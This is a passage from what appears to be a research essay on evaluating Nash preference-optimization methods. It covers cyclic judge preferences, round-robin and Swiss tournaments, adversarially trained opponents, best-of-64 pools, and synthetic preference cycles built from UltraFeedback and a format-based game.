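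*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found cyclic preferences among judges on AlpacaEval and recommends ranking the models with a round-robin and Bradley-Terry scores. Those scores hide the cycles that a Nash policy should withstand, so a fair comparison should also include the full table of results.

Counting cycles separately for each prompt would reveal cycles that the averages hide, but random verdicts among three models would also form a cycle a quarter of the time. The count is informative only if the same cycles appear when the verdicts are repeated.

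The other limit is the number of verdicts required. A round-robin of the eight configurations, with three seeds each, 805 prompts and both orders, takes about 406,000. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* also proposes a Swiss-style tournament, which needs fewer verdicts because it matches only some of the pairs.

### An opponent trained to win

A more demanding test is to freeze the finished policy and train an opponent to beat it. The opponent starts from the same initial model, and its reward is its win rate against the frozen policy under the preference function used in training. If it wins 60% of the time on new prompts, the duality gap is at least 0.2. For a method with a KL penalty, the payoff should include the penalties.

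Every method's opponent needs the same training budget and several attempts. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) uses a related search during training. It builds opponents that expose parts of the game that earlier data covered poorly.

A version that uses less compute needs no training. The evaluator samples 64 responses to each prompt from the starting model and eight from the frozen policy, finds the one of the 64 that wins most often against four of the policy's responses, and scores it against the other four. Selecting and scoring against the same responses would make the winner look stronger than it is, because its win rate is the highest of 64 noisy averages. Hosseini and colleagues use such a pool to construct an approximate Nash policy without training, and point out that the pool cannot contain good responses that the starting model almost never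 writes.

Both versions can miss a weakness. They can also find one that matters little in practice, because the opponent may win with text that exploits an error in the preference model. Such a win shows that the policy does not solve the game as defined, but people might still prefer the policy's answers. An independent judge should read the winning responses to see whether they are better or only exploit the preference model.

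### Preferences with a known cycle

The remaining test uses data built to contain a preference cycle. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) builds cycles from UltraFeedback, which rates each response separately on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. It looks for three responses where A beats B on one quality, B beats C on another, and C beats A on either of those qualities or a third. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* adds a fourth response that beats the other three.

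These sets are a good check on an annotator. A model that scores responses one at a time can get at most two of the three comparisons in a cycle right, so accuracy well above 67% on new cycles shows that the annotator can represent cyclic preferences. The fourth response is a useful control because a Nash policy should choose it every time. But the cycles exist only because the criterion changes from one comparison to the next, so they aren't evidence that people's preferences are cyclic.

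Training a policy requires a preference function that covers every response it might write. One option is a program that judges responses only by format, treating a plain paragraph as A, a bulleted list as B and a table as C, and picks the winner with the probabilities from the three-answer game. The Nash policy is then already known, and we can measure a trained model's mix of formats by counting.

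The best opponent's win rate can also be calculated directly from the counts. Measuring the mix of formats after every round would show whether a method settles or keeps cycling. Methods with a reference penalty should be compared with the Nash policy of the penalised game, which depends on τ and on how often the starting model uses each format.

A method that fails this test is unlikely to handle subtler cycles. Passing is weaker evidence that it can handle them, because three formats are far easier to explore than all possible answers, and the same cycle applies to every prompt. Real preferences may also contain few cycles, so a method could pass and still give users no better answers than iterative DPO.
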